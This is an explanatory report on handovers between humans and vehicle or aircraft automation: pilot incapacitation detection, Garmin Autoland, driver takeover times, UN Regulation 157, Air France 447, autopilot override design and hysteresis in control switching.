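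People can be slow to detect incapacitation, however. In a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen, which Rutten and colleagues cite, crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect a colleague's simulated subtle incapacitation, averaging 1.5 minutes. In 1.5 minutes, an airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 12 nautical miles, which usually does no harm if the autopilot is working. During an approach at 140 knots, it would descend more than 1,000 feet.

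In the 2023 survey, the most commonly reported sign was a colleague's closed eyes, which 3,369 respondents had noticed and a camera could detect. But 1,943 had noticed inappropriate actions or reactions, and 1,042 irrational professional behaviour. To recognise these signs, a machine would have to work out what a competent pilot would do in the same situation. Researchers have proposed systems that compare a pilot's inputs with the weather, terrain and flight path, but nobody has put one into practical use.

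The safety that a second pilot adds is hard to measure because nobody knows how often pilots have quietly taken over from incapacitated colleagues. Rutten and colleagues take the small number of accidents as a sign that the arrangement works. ICAO's recommended method of assessing medical risk assumes that a second pilot reduces the danger by a factor of 1,000. Applying that factor to the upper estimate for pilots aged 45 to 54 gives about one uncontrolled case in two billion flight hours.

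A second pilot gives much less protection against a cause that affects both pilots, as hypoxia did on Helios Airways flight 522 in 2005. After a rapid loss of pressure above 35,000 feet, a pilot without an oxygen mask has about 15 seconds of useful consciousness, so both pilots may be incapacitated before either notices the other's symptoms. Hypoxia does not affect a machine, which can also measure cabin pressure directly instead of inferring hypoxia from the pilots' behaviour.

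### Flying with one pilot awake

Under the manufacturers' proposal, known as extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly the cruise while the other slept. If the pilot at the controls collapsed, the aircraft would have to operate without a pilot until the other had woken and taken over, which could take several minutes. It would have to be able to descend if the cabin lost pressure, avoid other aircraft and respond to an engine fire. The waking pilot might also need time to overcome sleep inertia (grogginess after waking).

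The reliability a detector needs depends on how serious a missed case would be. Rutten and colleagues class a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", so it should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Sudden, total incapacitation occurs only about once in two million hours among pilots aged 45 to 54, even at their upper estimate, so an aircraft with no detector would apparently meet this requirement. The requirement would be demanding only for more common conditions such as severe fatigue, which they also want the system to detect.

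Simons and colleagues suggest that a sudden loss of consciousness in the only pilot at the controls might be "catastrophic", because that pilot might be unable to wake the other pilot in time. The standard for catastrophic failures allows one per billion hours, so with 522 cases per billion hours, the detector and the automation behind it could fail in only about one case in 522. Under the other classification, no detector would be needed. Ries Simons is an author of both papers, so they are not independent, but they show that the question is unsettled.

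In 2025 EASA concluded, as quoted by the pilots' union ALPA, that equivalent safety could not be sufficiently demonstrated with current cockpits and within the limits of the research. EASA named monitoring pilots for incapacitation as one of the main problems, along with fatigue, sleep inertia, the loss of cross-checks between pilots and the need to use the toilet.

This finding means that the evidence was insufficient, partly because manufacturers had not supplied it. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *D-9 Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, could not estimate how well new systems would support the briefings between pilots, because the manufacturers had given no details of them. A regulator can reasonably count this lack of evidence against the proposal, since the manufacturers are asking for the change. But it does not show that no future cockpit could be safe enough.

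EASA now wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" equipment, including monitors of alertness and incapacitation, and to prove its benefit in normal two-pilot flights first. This is a sensible way to measure false alarms, because the other pilot can say whether an alarm was right, but it will be a slow way to measure missed collapses. At the upper estimate of the incapacitation rate for pilots aged 45 to 54, it would take about 19 million pilot-hours to record ten real cases of sudden, total incapacitation.

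### How Garmin Autoland decides

Light aircraft and small business aircraft often have only one pilot, and many carry a system that takes over if that pilot stops responding. Garmin, an American maker of cockpit electronics, introduced its system, Autoland, in aircraft certified from 2020 onwards. Anybody on board can start it by pressing a marked button. It can also start by itself in three situations: a loss of cabin pressure, unstable flight and prolonged inactivity by the pilot (British Civil Aviation Authority, *Garmin Emergency Autoland*, 2024).

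None of these directly measures the pilot's health, so the system usually intervenes more mildly before it takes over. AOPA, an American association of aircraft owners and pilots, explains that the controls first nudge the aircraft back when it banks too steeply or flies too fast or too slowly. If the pilot keeps fighting this, as a disoriented pilot might, an autopilot mode turns on and levels the aircraft. If the pilot leaves that mode on for long enough, Autoland follows. According to Twin & Turbine (2019), the system prompts an inactive pilot, starts an emergency descent if there is no answer, and then prompts again. A pilot who answers keeps control.

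A loss of cabin pressure also triggers an emergency descent, by default to 15,000 feet. A hypoxic pilot may recover in thicker air, so the descent treats the likely cause of incapacitation before the system has established whether the pilot is incapacitated. After the descent, the system checks whether the pilot responds and activates Autoland if not, according to the FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*.

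The pilot then has one more chance to stop it. The Civil Aviation Authority gives a delay of two minutes before the machine takes control after an automatic activation, and of 10 seconds at most after somebody presses the button. Once in control, Autoland does the following:

1. It sets the transponder to the emergency code and announces the emergency by radio.
2. It chooses an airport within 200 nautical miles, or within the range of the remaining fuel if that is less.
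3. It flies straight and level for 25 seconds, unless terrain is close, so that controllers can move other aircraft out of the way.
4. It flies to the airport, avoiding terrain and, if it has the data, bad weather.
5. It lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and, in some aircraft, shuts down the engines.

Other people have to keep clear of an aircraft under Autoland's control, because the system cannot detect other aircraft, does not follow collision-avoidance advice, and does not break off a landing if something is blocking the runway. Recent versions of the software can read notices of closed runways, but not every aircraft has these versions. A needless activation can therefore inconvenience or endanger people outside the aircraft as well as those in it.

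The pilot can cancel Autoland at any time by pressing the red autopilot disconnect button or the autopilot button on the control panel. Because the pilot can immediately reverse a takeover, it is reasonable for the system to act on such indirect signs of incapacity. But a confused pilot or a frightened passenger can cancel a necessary takeover just as easily, so Garmin displays a message explaining how to turn the system back on.

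### The King Air over Colorado

On 20 December 2025, Autoland landed an aircraft in a real emergency for the first time. The aircraft, a Beechcraft King Air B200 twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. According to a statement by its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation*, the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. Both pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically, and the system chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver.

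A synthetic voice then announced "pilot incapacitation" on the tower's frequency and predicted a landing in 19 minutes. Neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator says the pilots deliberately left the system on while they monitored it, and were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator also called the system "all-or-nothing". The pilots could keep all of its help or cancel it, but could not, for example, let it fly while they handled the radio themselves.

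Controllers could not tell that the announcement was wrong. They treated the King Air as if it had no working radio and kept other aircraft away from it. After it landed, they expected the airport to stay closed for at least 30 to 60 minutes. AOPA's *King Air autolands in Colorado* found no human voice from the aircraft in a recording of the tower frequency and could not explain the pilots' silence.

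The way Autoland handles the radio may explain it. According to the Civil Aviation Authority, when somebody on board presses the transmit button, the system sends the call on the international emergency frequency. Another pilot, who had just taken off from the airport, told AIN that he heard a man on that frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say they had lost cabin pressure. If the man was one of the crew, they did correct the announcement, but the tower may not have heard them.

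The alarm was false in the sense that the pilots were not incapacitated, but the loss of pressure was real, by the operator's account, and the pilots wanted the help. The system had detected low pressure and received no cancellation, which would happen whether the pilots had passed out or were content to let it fly. Autoland's radio message always includes "pilot incapacitation", even when a healthy pilot has pressed the button. A message that the aircraft was landing automatically and that nobody had cancelled the landing would have been accurate in either case, and controllers could still have prepared for the worst.

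Nearly everything known about the crew's reasons comes from their employer, which had an interest in defending them. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA said it was investigating, while the NTSB was still deciding whether to investigate. Neither agency appears to have published a report since.

In *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, Daleo (2026) still counted only one recorded activation in a real emergency as of October 2026, so there is no recorded case of Autoland rescuing a pilot who was actually incapacitated. Such cases should be rare. If 2,500 aircraft each flew 300 hours a year with one pilot aged 45 to 54, there would be about one sudden, total incapacitation every two and a half years, based on the upper estimate for airline pilots. The fleet was also much smaller until recently, with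 only about 800 equipped aircraft in mid-2024 by the Civil Aviation Authority's count.

The same record provides little evidence of how often Autoland activates needlessly. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that Garmin called the Colorado landing the first use "from start-to-finish" in an actual emergency. That wording does not rule out activations that a fit pilot cancelled within seconds, and people outside the aircraft might not hear about those.

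## How quickly people can take control back

Most drivers touch the steering wheel or the brake within a few seconds of a takeover request. They can take much longer to understand the traffic and steer steadily.

Experimenters mostly measure how long drivers take to begin using the controls. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines this takeover time as the interval between the request to take over and the driver's first conscious input. Experimenters usually count an input once the steering wheel has turned by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by more than 10 per cent. By then the driver has noticed the signal, made sense of it, chosen a response and moved hands or feet to the controls. Researchers judge takeover quality separately, by such things as how hard the driver brakes, how well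 the car keeps its lane and how close it comes to a collision.

### Touching the controls and understanding the road

Drivers can take control back quickly but do it poorly. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues in 2013, the car asked drivers to take over either 5 or 7 seconds before it reached an obstacle. Drivers given 5 seconds took over after 2.1 seconds on average, and those given 7 seconds took over after 2.9. Schwarz and colleagues note that the drivers given 5 seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots. Those given 7 seconds used some of the extra time to decide what to do.

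Schwarz and colleagues tried to measure how long the rest of the process takes. Their drivers, who had been answering trivia questions on a tablet, took physical control an average of 4.1 seconds after a standard request. In many cases they needed more than 20 seconds to return to a normal pattern of looking at the road, and their steering varied more in the first 30 seconds than in the next 30. Schwarz and colleagues infer that for 15 to 25 seconds a driver may be in control of the car but liable to miss a hazard. An earlier study by Merat and colleagues found that drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 to stabilise the car completely.

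The gap is probably real, but the gaze figure may exaggerate it. The eye tracker averaged its output over a running window of 17 seconds. Suppose a driver looks at the road 10 per cent of the time before the request and 80 per cent afterwards. If the window covers the preceding 17 seconds, the average takes nearly 15 seconds to reach 70 per cent, the level the researchers treated as normal, even though the driver's behaviour changed at once. The steering figure is also hard to interpret, because the drivers met roadworks, a sharp curve or a slow vehicle soon after they took over. Somebody who had driven by hand all along might have steered unevenly there too.

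An experiment in which the automation failed without warning gives better evidence that distraction harms the quality of takeovers. *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes how drivers made one simulated trip while reading roadside message signs, and another while also searching for symbols on a screen near the gear lever. With the added search task, they took longer to take over and left their lane significantly more often. Their eyes also moved more erratically after the failure, presumably because they were looking at both the road and the dashboard for an explanation.

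### What makes drivers faster or slower

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. Most were simulator experiments like the one by Schwarz and colleagues, though some gave no takeover request and left drivers to notice the hazard themselves. Only five used a real car. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, each for one group of drivers under one set of conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

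The table gives the average effect of changing one condition within a study. The last column marks comparisons based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on takeover time | Five or fewer studies |
|---|---|---|
| More time before the hazard | 1.35 seconds slower | No |
| Holding a device | 1.33 seconds slower | No |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | 0.29 seconds slower | No |
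| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster | No |
| A takeover request instead of none | 0.58 seconds faster | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds slower | Yes |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 seconds slower | Yes |
| A sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster | Yes |
| A vibration instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 seconds faster | Yes |

Drivers take longer to resume control when they are given more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly people can act from how quickly they want to. Given time, a driver checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before taking the wheel. The longest average takeover time in the collection came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, while drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. When Schwarz and colleagues gave drivers 30 seconds' notice of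 a motorway exit, in three stages of rising urgency, the largest group waited about 22 seconds. A long takeover time may therefore mean only that the driver saw no reason to hurry.

Holding a phone slows a takeover because the driver has to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues recommend prohibiting handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent, and suggest mounted displays instead. Tasks that only occupied the ears or the mind had no significant effect on takeover time, but they may still have reduced takeover quality. Warnings that indicate where the hazard is did not make drivers faster, but they may help drivers respond correctly.

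Age had no clear effect, possibly because older drivers are more cautious and make up for slower reactions by taking over even when they do not strictly need to.

Takeovers have been faster on real roads. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the meta-analysis, from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. The drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so the figure is a poor guide to how quickly somebody watching a film would respond.

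### Why the average is the wrong figure to design for

A system that allowed drivers only the average takeover time would fail a large share of them. Takeover times are skewed, with many drivers slightly faster than the average and a few very much slower. One common way to model such times is to assume that their logarithms follow a normal distribution. If the times have mean m and standard deviation s, the chance that a driver takes longer than t seconds is then

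P(T > t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ) / σ), where σ² = ln(1 + s²/m²) and μ = ln m − σ²/2

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In one experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who were talking on the phone in heavy traffic took a mean of 3.66 seconds to touch the controls, with a standard deviation of 1.24 seconds. On this model, 43 per cent of them would take longer than the mean. About 1 in 60 would not have touched the controls after 7 seconds, and about 1 in 1,500 after 10.

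Drivers also need time for the manoeuvre after they first touch the controls. In another experiment, drivers needed at least 4 seconds between taking over and reaching the hazard to keep collisions below a limit the researchers had set. If the same were true of Körber's drivers, a request 7 seconds before the hazard would come too late for about two-thirds of them, and a request 10 seconds before it would come too late for about 1 in 20.

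The slowest takeovers on real roads probably take longer than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues point out that the averages leave out drivers who never responded, and that accidents may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Most of the studies also tested the same people repeatedly, and practice makes people faster. But nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so some participants may have hurried less than they would on a road. Zhang and colleagues conclude that they cannot determine from their data how much time would be safe.

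Experiments have not settled how long the time budget should be, meaning the time between the request to take over and the point at which the automation can no longer cope. Liang and colleagues found that researchers commonly allow distracted drivers 7 seconds, while recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. But eight of the eleven studies they tabulate recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one tested. Such experiments show that the shorter budgets are inadequate, but provide little evidence of how much time is enough.

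Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds, more than twice the average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A predicted budget would suit different drivers better than a fixed one, and would avoid requests so early that drivers dismiss them as false alarms. But the car must predict the takeover time before the driver responds, from signs such as gaze and posture, and its worst errors would be for unusually slow drivers, whom the buffer is meant to protect. The car also cannot always give drivers the time they need, for example when a lorry drops its load 3 seconds ahead.

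### The transition demand in UN Regulation 157

A safer design does not depend on the driver responding in time. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes this approach for automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways without input from the driver. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and had 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty register (2020). It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN working party sent a further supplement for a vote in June 2026.

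The regulation calls a takeover request a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, events follow in this order:

| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal with a sound or a vibration, switches off films and games on its own displays, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include one the driver can feel |
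| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre and switches on the hazard lights |
| End of the manoeuvre | Comes to a stop and switches the system off until the next time the engine is started |

The 10 seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer may give drivers longer. However, after a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin at once. The car should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² as it stops. If it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, it moves to a safer place, such as the hard shoulder. Otherwise it stops in its own lane, which protects the unresponsive driver from steering into something but exposes the car to traffic from behind.

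For events known in advance, such as the driver's exit, the request to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

When something unexpected happens, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the event. At 130 km/h, its sensors are required to see only 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about 4 seconds. A driver who took the full 10 seconds to respond would be too late to avoid a stationary lorry detected at that range. The regulation makes the car responsible for avoiding the lorry, so it must keep driving during the transition and brake or swerve if a collision is imminent. If the automation still works, a driver who responds slowly should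 cause an unnecessary stop rather than a crash.

The car must also check beforehand that the driver is available to take over. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movements, have each indicated otherwise within the last 30 seconds. When the driver counts as unavailable, the car gives a warning, and at most 15 seconds later it asks the driver to take over. If a manufacturer used all the time allowed, a driver who fell asleep at 130 km/h would travel about 2 kilometres before the car began to stop.

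The regulation does less to ensure takeover quality. During a takeover request, the system may switch off when the driver takes hold of the wheel and the car judges the driver to be attentive, for instance because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This rules out a driver who grabs the wheel while still reading, but a driver can look at the road without understanding what is there. The car may reduce its steering support gradually to ease the handover, and its emergency braking must stay on.

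### Pilots who have been asleep

If one pilot flies the cruise while the other sleeps, sleep inertia may delay the sleeping pilot's return to the controls. *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes simulator experiments that EASA commissioned on such flights. Crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich over nine test days in September 2024. In one scenario a passenger's illness slowly worsened, and in the other the aircraft lost two hydraulic systems. The pilot alone at the controls had to decide when to call the other back.

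The resting pilots were awake, in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. A researcher brought each one back about two minutes after the call, and the crew then had to act as if the pilot had been asleep. During a 15-minute recovery period, the resting pilot could not touch anything or take part in decisions. The experiment could therefore show how a lone pilot copes while waiting for help, but not whether 15 minutes is the right wait. It also included too few crews to estimate how often things would go wrong.

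Little evidence supports any particular figure. At a project workshop in February 2024 (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*), Dorothee Fischer of the German Aerospace Center said none of the sleep inertia studies her team had reviewed involved pilots. All had tested healthy adults in laboratories, on tasks her team could not translate into flying. Another participant, Rui Pombal, said studies fairly consistently pointed to 30 to 35 minutes. An airliner cruising at 480 knots covers 120 nautical miles in 15 minutes and 280 in 35.

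The researchers planned a separate experiment on pilots who had actually slept. It would begin at midnight, and the pilots would enter the simulator at five or six in the morning, when the researchers hoped they would be tired enough to fall asleep in reclined seats. Their reactions to sounds or flashes of light would then help measure their recovery. Fischer thought a woken pilot might be fit for one task after two minutes but for another only after ten, much as a driver can hold the wheel before understanding the traffic.

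Shorter naps would reduce the problem, because people who wake before reaching deep sleep are less groggy. But they also get less rest, which is the purpose of the nap. The A350 experiment allowed 150 minutes away from duty, including waking, recovery and a briefing, so even the assumed 15 minutes took up a tenth of that time.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, the pilots of Air France flight 447 took over from the autopilot almost at once but still lost the aircraft. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night, with two co-pilots at the controls and the captain resting. Ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. One of the co-pilots announced within seconds that he had the controls, which would count as a fast takeover by the measure used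 in driving research.

The autopilot had disconnected because it no longer had reliable airspeed data, and the pilots had to fly with the same faulty data. They also had to work out why it had disconnected, and the aircraft had just lost its firm protection against stalling. The co-pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was stalling, and the crew never recognised it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

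The emergency lasted less than four and a half minutes, so under the 15-minute recovery rule in the A350 experiment, a captain who had been asleep would not have helped handle it.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar conditions and kept control, so this kind of handover need not end in disaster. The pilots did not need to manoeuvre quickly, because the aircraft was flying level when the autopilot disconnected, and a suitable pitch and thrust would have kept it flying safely without any airspeed reading. In principle, automation could have held those settings for the minute the sensors needed to recover, much as a car under Regulation 157 has to keep driving while its driver gets ready. Instead, the autopilot handed over control immediately, when the pilots knew least about what was wrong.

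### A right to take over at any time

A machine that lets the human take over at any time must also be able to carry on until the human is ready. Otherwise the human gets control before they can use it well, as happened to the crew of Air France Flight 447.

It is less clear what should happen when a person takes control from a machine that is working properly. A driver who reaches for the wheel after an hour of reading may be no better prepared than one who receives a takeover request. Merat and Louw suggest that people should have less authority to take control after longer periods of automation. The evidence on takeover quality gives this some support, but the handicap it shows usually passes within a minute. This is a better reason to keep some automatic support after the driver takes over than to refuse the driver control. Refusal would also be dangerous if the automation had an undetected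 failure, since the driver would then have to act immediately.

Regulation 157 comes close to this compromise. According to its introduction, the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed rules let the car reduce or suppress a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision, and delay switching the system off until an emergency manoeuvre has removed the danger.

Merat and Louw also ask whether a working system should give control to an impaired driver who requests it. More time would help a distracted driver, but a drunk driver will be no fitter to drive 30 seconds later. If the car could reliably tell the two apart, there would be good reason for it to keep driving or stop when the driver is drunk. If it can't, it will either sometimes give control to a drunk driver or sometimes refuse it to a sober one.

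## What makes an override work

A driver or pilot who is ready to take control still needs a way to do so. Rule 25.1329, which has the same number in Europe and the United States, sets the requirements for autopilots on large aircraft. EASA publishes the European version with detailed guidance on how to comply. It uses "override" to mean an attempt to oppose or change what the autopilot is doing without switching it off first. In everyday use, the word also covers switching the autopilot off, which pilots usually do by pressing a button.

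### A control that people can find in a hurry

The rule requires a quick disengagement control for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, and others on the thrust levers for the autothrust, which sets engine power. Under EASA's guidance, a pilot should be able to reach the autopilot button without changing grip, find it without looking, and press it while the other hand is on the thrust levers. Pressing it should not move the wheel. Manufacturers should also consider whether pilots can still reach the button when the wheel is turned far to one side or they are pulling hard on it, as they might when fighting a faulty autopilot.

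The FAA's guidance lists the same criteria. In EASA's *Comment Response Document (CRD) to Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 18/2006* (2007), the FAA argues that one criterion, being able to press the button with the other hand on the thrust levers, restates the rule and is therefore compulsory. EASA replies that the criterion only interprets the rule's phrase "readily accessible", and keeps the word "should". A manufacturer that wants approval from both regulators has to satisfy the stricter one, so the difference hardly matters to it.

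Under stress, people tend to reach for what they are used to. EASA reports that pilots have confused the speed and heading knobs, and have activated the wrong thrust function because the switches differ between aircraft types. It therefore recommends distinct knob shapes and similar controls across types.

People also need to know that the override has worked. When the autopilot disengages, the rule requires a light and a sound that differ from every other warning in the cockpit. The sound should last for at least one full cycle, even if a pilot pressed the button on purpose, so that the rest of the crew hears it. A switch's position does not count as an indication, because the system may not have entered the mode the switch shows.

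Britain approves automated lane keeping systems under UN Regulation 157, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The regulation requires the off switch to stay visible while the system is driving. When the system switches off, the car must not automatically start another function that continuously steers or controls the speed. Without this rule, a driver might switch off one system and not realise that another had taken over.

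### A way out that does not share the fault

A disconnect button is useless if the fault that makes the autopilot misbehave also disables the button. Rule 25.1329 requires manufacturers to assess what would happen if the autopilot did not disengage on command. If the assessment shows that pilots need a second way to disengage it, EASA wants the second to be independent of the first and within easy reach of both pilots. EASA accepts, for instance, a disengage bar on the control panel or switching the autopilot's engage switch to "off". It does not accept circuit breakers, presumably because a pilot would have to find the right one while the aircraft was misbehaving.

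Whether controls fail independently matters more than how many there are. Suppose one button fails once in 10,000 uses and a second once in 1,000. If their failures are independent, both will fail once in 10 million uses. But if they share a computer that fails once in 100,000 uses, the pilot will lose both about a hundred times as often. EASA also asks manufacturers to consider hidden faults, since a backup that is rarely used can stay broken for a long time without anyone noticing.

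An override must stop the machine and leave the person with controls that work. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the switches that stopped the faulty trim software also stopped the pilots' own electric trim. Regulation 157 requires a car that is driving itself to operate whatever the driver would need to take over at any time, such as the demister, wipers and lights. It also requires the driver to be in control of the steering when pressing the off switch. A manufacturer can ensure this by putting the switch on the steering wheel or by having the car check that the driver is holding the wheel.

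### No jolt when the machine lets go

Disengaging an autopilot can disturb an aircraft's flight. If one wing has collected more ice than the other, for example, the autopilot holds the controls to one side to keep the aircraft level, and the aircraft may roll suddenly when the autopilot disengages. The rule limits the size of such disturbances, which it calls transients. In normal conditions, disengaging the autopilot must cause no more than a minor transient, with slightly more work for the crew or some discomfort for the passengers. After a fault or in unusual weather, the rule allows a significant transient, which can greatly reduce the safety margin and even cause non-fatal injuries. But the crew should still be able to cope without exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

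EASA also recommends alerting the crew before such a jolt, a principle it calls "Bark before Bite". It reports that autopilots have sometimes worked at the limit of their authority for a long time without the crew knowing, and that crews can then lose control when the autopilot disengages. Such an alert might have prepared the crew of China Airlines flight 006, whose 747 rolled to the right after the captain disconnected an autopilot that was compensating for a failed engine.

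A pilot who pushes against an engaged autopilot can cause a jolt. Aircraft have a trim system, which adjusts the tail so the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling to hold the nose steady. If a pilot pushes gently forward, the autopilot may oppose the push by trimming the nose up. The pilot may not know this, and may even be trying to help the autopilot. The forces roughly balance until the pilot lets go or the autopilot disengages, and then the nose rises sharply. EASA therefore requires manufacturers to show that a small, sustained push does not create a hazard.

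### Too easy and too hard

Pilots who have to avoid another aircraft may pull on the controls before they think of the autopilot's disconnect button. EASA's guidance therefore says the autopilot should normally disengage when a pilot moves the controls hard enough to show that they intend to overpower it, but not when somebody bumps the control column while getting into a seat. EASA has found 111 newtons (25 pounds) to be a suitable threshold on some aircraft, except during the approach. Manufacturers may set it higher for approaches, landings and go-arounds, when an accidental disconnection near the ground would be most dangerous.

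This threshold can keep an accidental bump from disengaging the autopilot, but not a pilot's collapse. A force of 111 newtons is roughly the weight of 11 kilograms, and an unconscious pilot slumped over the column could easily press that hard, disengaging the autopilot when the pilot is unable to fly. With two pilots on the flight deck, the warning would alert the other one, but a pilot flying alone would not have that protection. Raising the threshold enough to exclude a slumped body would also prevent some frightened or injured pilots from taking over, so force alone cannot distinguish a collapse from a deliberate override.

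Regulation 157 requires a driver to exceed a threshold of both force and duration to override the steering. The threshold must vary with signs of attentiveness, such as whether the driver is looking ahead or in the mirrors, so a car can require a harder or longer push from a driver whose head is down. The regulation does not set the figures, so each manufacturer has to justify its own. The off switch must also be protected, for example with a long press or a double press.

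If a driver presses the brake or accelerator without holding the wheel, the system stays on and issues a takeover request. So if a driver collapses with a foot on the brake and no hand on the wheel, the car may slow down, but it keeps steering, and it starts its minimum-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. However, the system switches off if the driver overrides it with a pedal while holding the wheel, and the regulation does not require the driver to be attentive in this case. A collapsed driver whose hand stayed on the wheel might therefore switch it off, much as the dead driver's legs held down the pedal on the train at Waterfall.

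### When a car may ignore the steering wheel

The driver's right to override the system under Regulation 157 has several exceptions.

| Situation | What the car may do |
|---|---|
| The push on the wheel is too light or too brief | Treat it as accidental |
| The car detects that the driver's steering is about to cause a collision | Reduce or suppress the steering |
| The car is already braking or swerving to avoid a collision | Delay switching off until the danger has passed |
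| The car or the system has failed severely | Follow a strategy that the manufacturer has declared in advance |

The second exception comes closest to hard protection. It applies only when a collision is imminent, which the regulation defines as one that the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². Stopping at that rate from a speed of v metres per second takes v² / 10 metres. At 130 km/h this is 130 metres, so the car could refuse to let the driver steer into a lane where the traffic had stopped 100 metres ahead. At 60 km/h the distance is only 28 metres.

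This exception is reasonable when the driver has missed something, but it makes the override depend on the car's sensors, so a false reading could block a swerve the driver needs to make. The regulation also allows soft protection, in which the car reduces the driver's input without suppressing it.

### A gap between the thresholds

Once a person has taken control, the system needs a rule for when the machine may have it back. Suppose the rule gives control to whichever would do better at that moment. When the two are nearly equal, small fluctuations could pass control back and forth many times a minute, which engineers call chattering. Household thermostats avoid this by turning the heating on at, say, 19 degrees and off at 21, and leaving it as it was in between. This dependence on the previous state is called hysteresis.

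*Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle* (2017) uses a margin of this kind to choose between controllers for an uncrewed boat. Each controller has a score μ, and lower scores are better. The boat changes controller only when

(1 + m) × μ_best ≤ μ_current

where m is a positive constant. If m is 0.1 and the current controller scores 100, a rival with a score of 95 does not replace it, but one with a score of 90 does. The old controller would then have to score below 82 to return.

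Waiting is another way to create a gap. In *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023), a robot switches from its normal controller, which has learned from data, to a cautious one when the risk is too high. The robot switches back only after the risk has been acceptable for T seconds. The delay prevents chattering and lets the normal controller start from a safer state.

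In both examples, control switches between machines, which can take over instantly. People need a wider gap, because a driver may take 15 seconds or more to steer steadily after taking over. Regulation 157 mostly avoids the problem by letting the system start driving again only after a deliberate action by the driver.

### Putting a price on switching

In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) calculate when a human and a machine that share a goal should exchange control. One of the two has control at each time step. A human who has control can always keep it. When the machine has control, the human can try to override it alone, which succeeds with probability p, or both can agree to a handover, which always succeeds.

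A handover causes a loss of h to the human, for example in effort and attention, and a loss of a to the machine. Let D be the expected future loss if the machine stays in control, minus the expected future loss if the human has control. If D is positive, the human would do better from now on. When the machine is in control, the choices compare as follows.

| Choice | Expected cost compared with leaving the machine in control |
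|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | 0 |
| The human tries to override alone | h − pD |
| Both agree to hand over to the human | h + a − D |

The best choice is the one with the lowest cost. The human should override alone when the benefit of human control is large enough to justify the effort, but too small to justify involving the machine:

h/p ≤ D ≤ a/(1 − p)

When the machine has control, they should agree to a handover if D is greater than both a/(1 − p) and h + a. Otherwise the machine should stay in control. When the human has control, they should return it to the machine only if D ≤ −(h + a), meaning that the machine would do better by at least the full loss from switching.

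These thresholds produce hysteresis, although Banik and Hovakimyan do not use the word. Control passes to the human only when D is clearly positive and returns to the machine only when D is clearly negative. In between, control stays where it is. Higher switching costs widen the gap between the thresholds.

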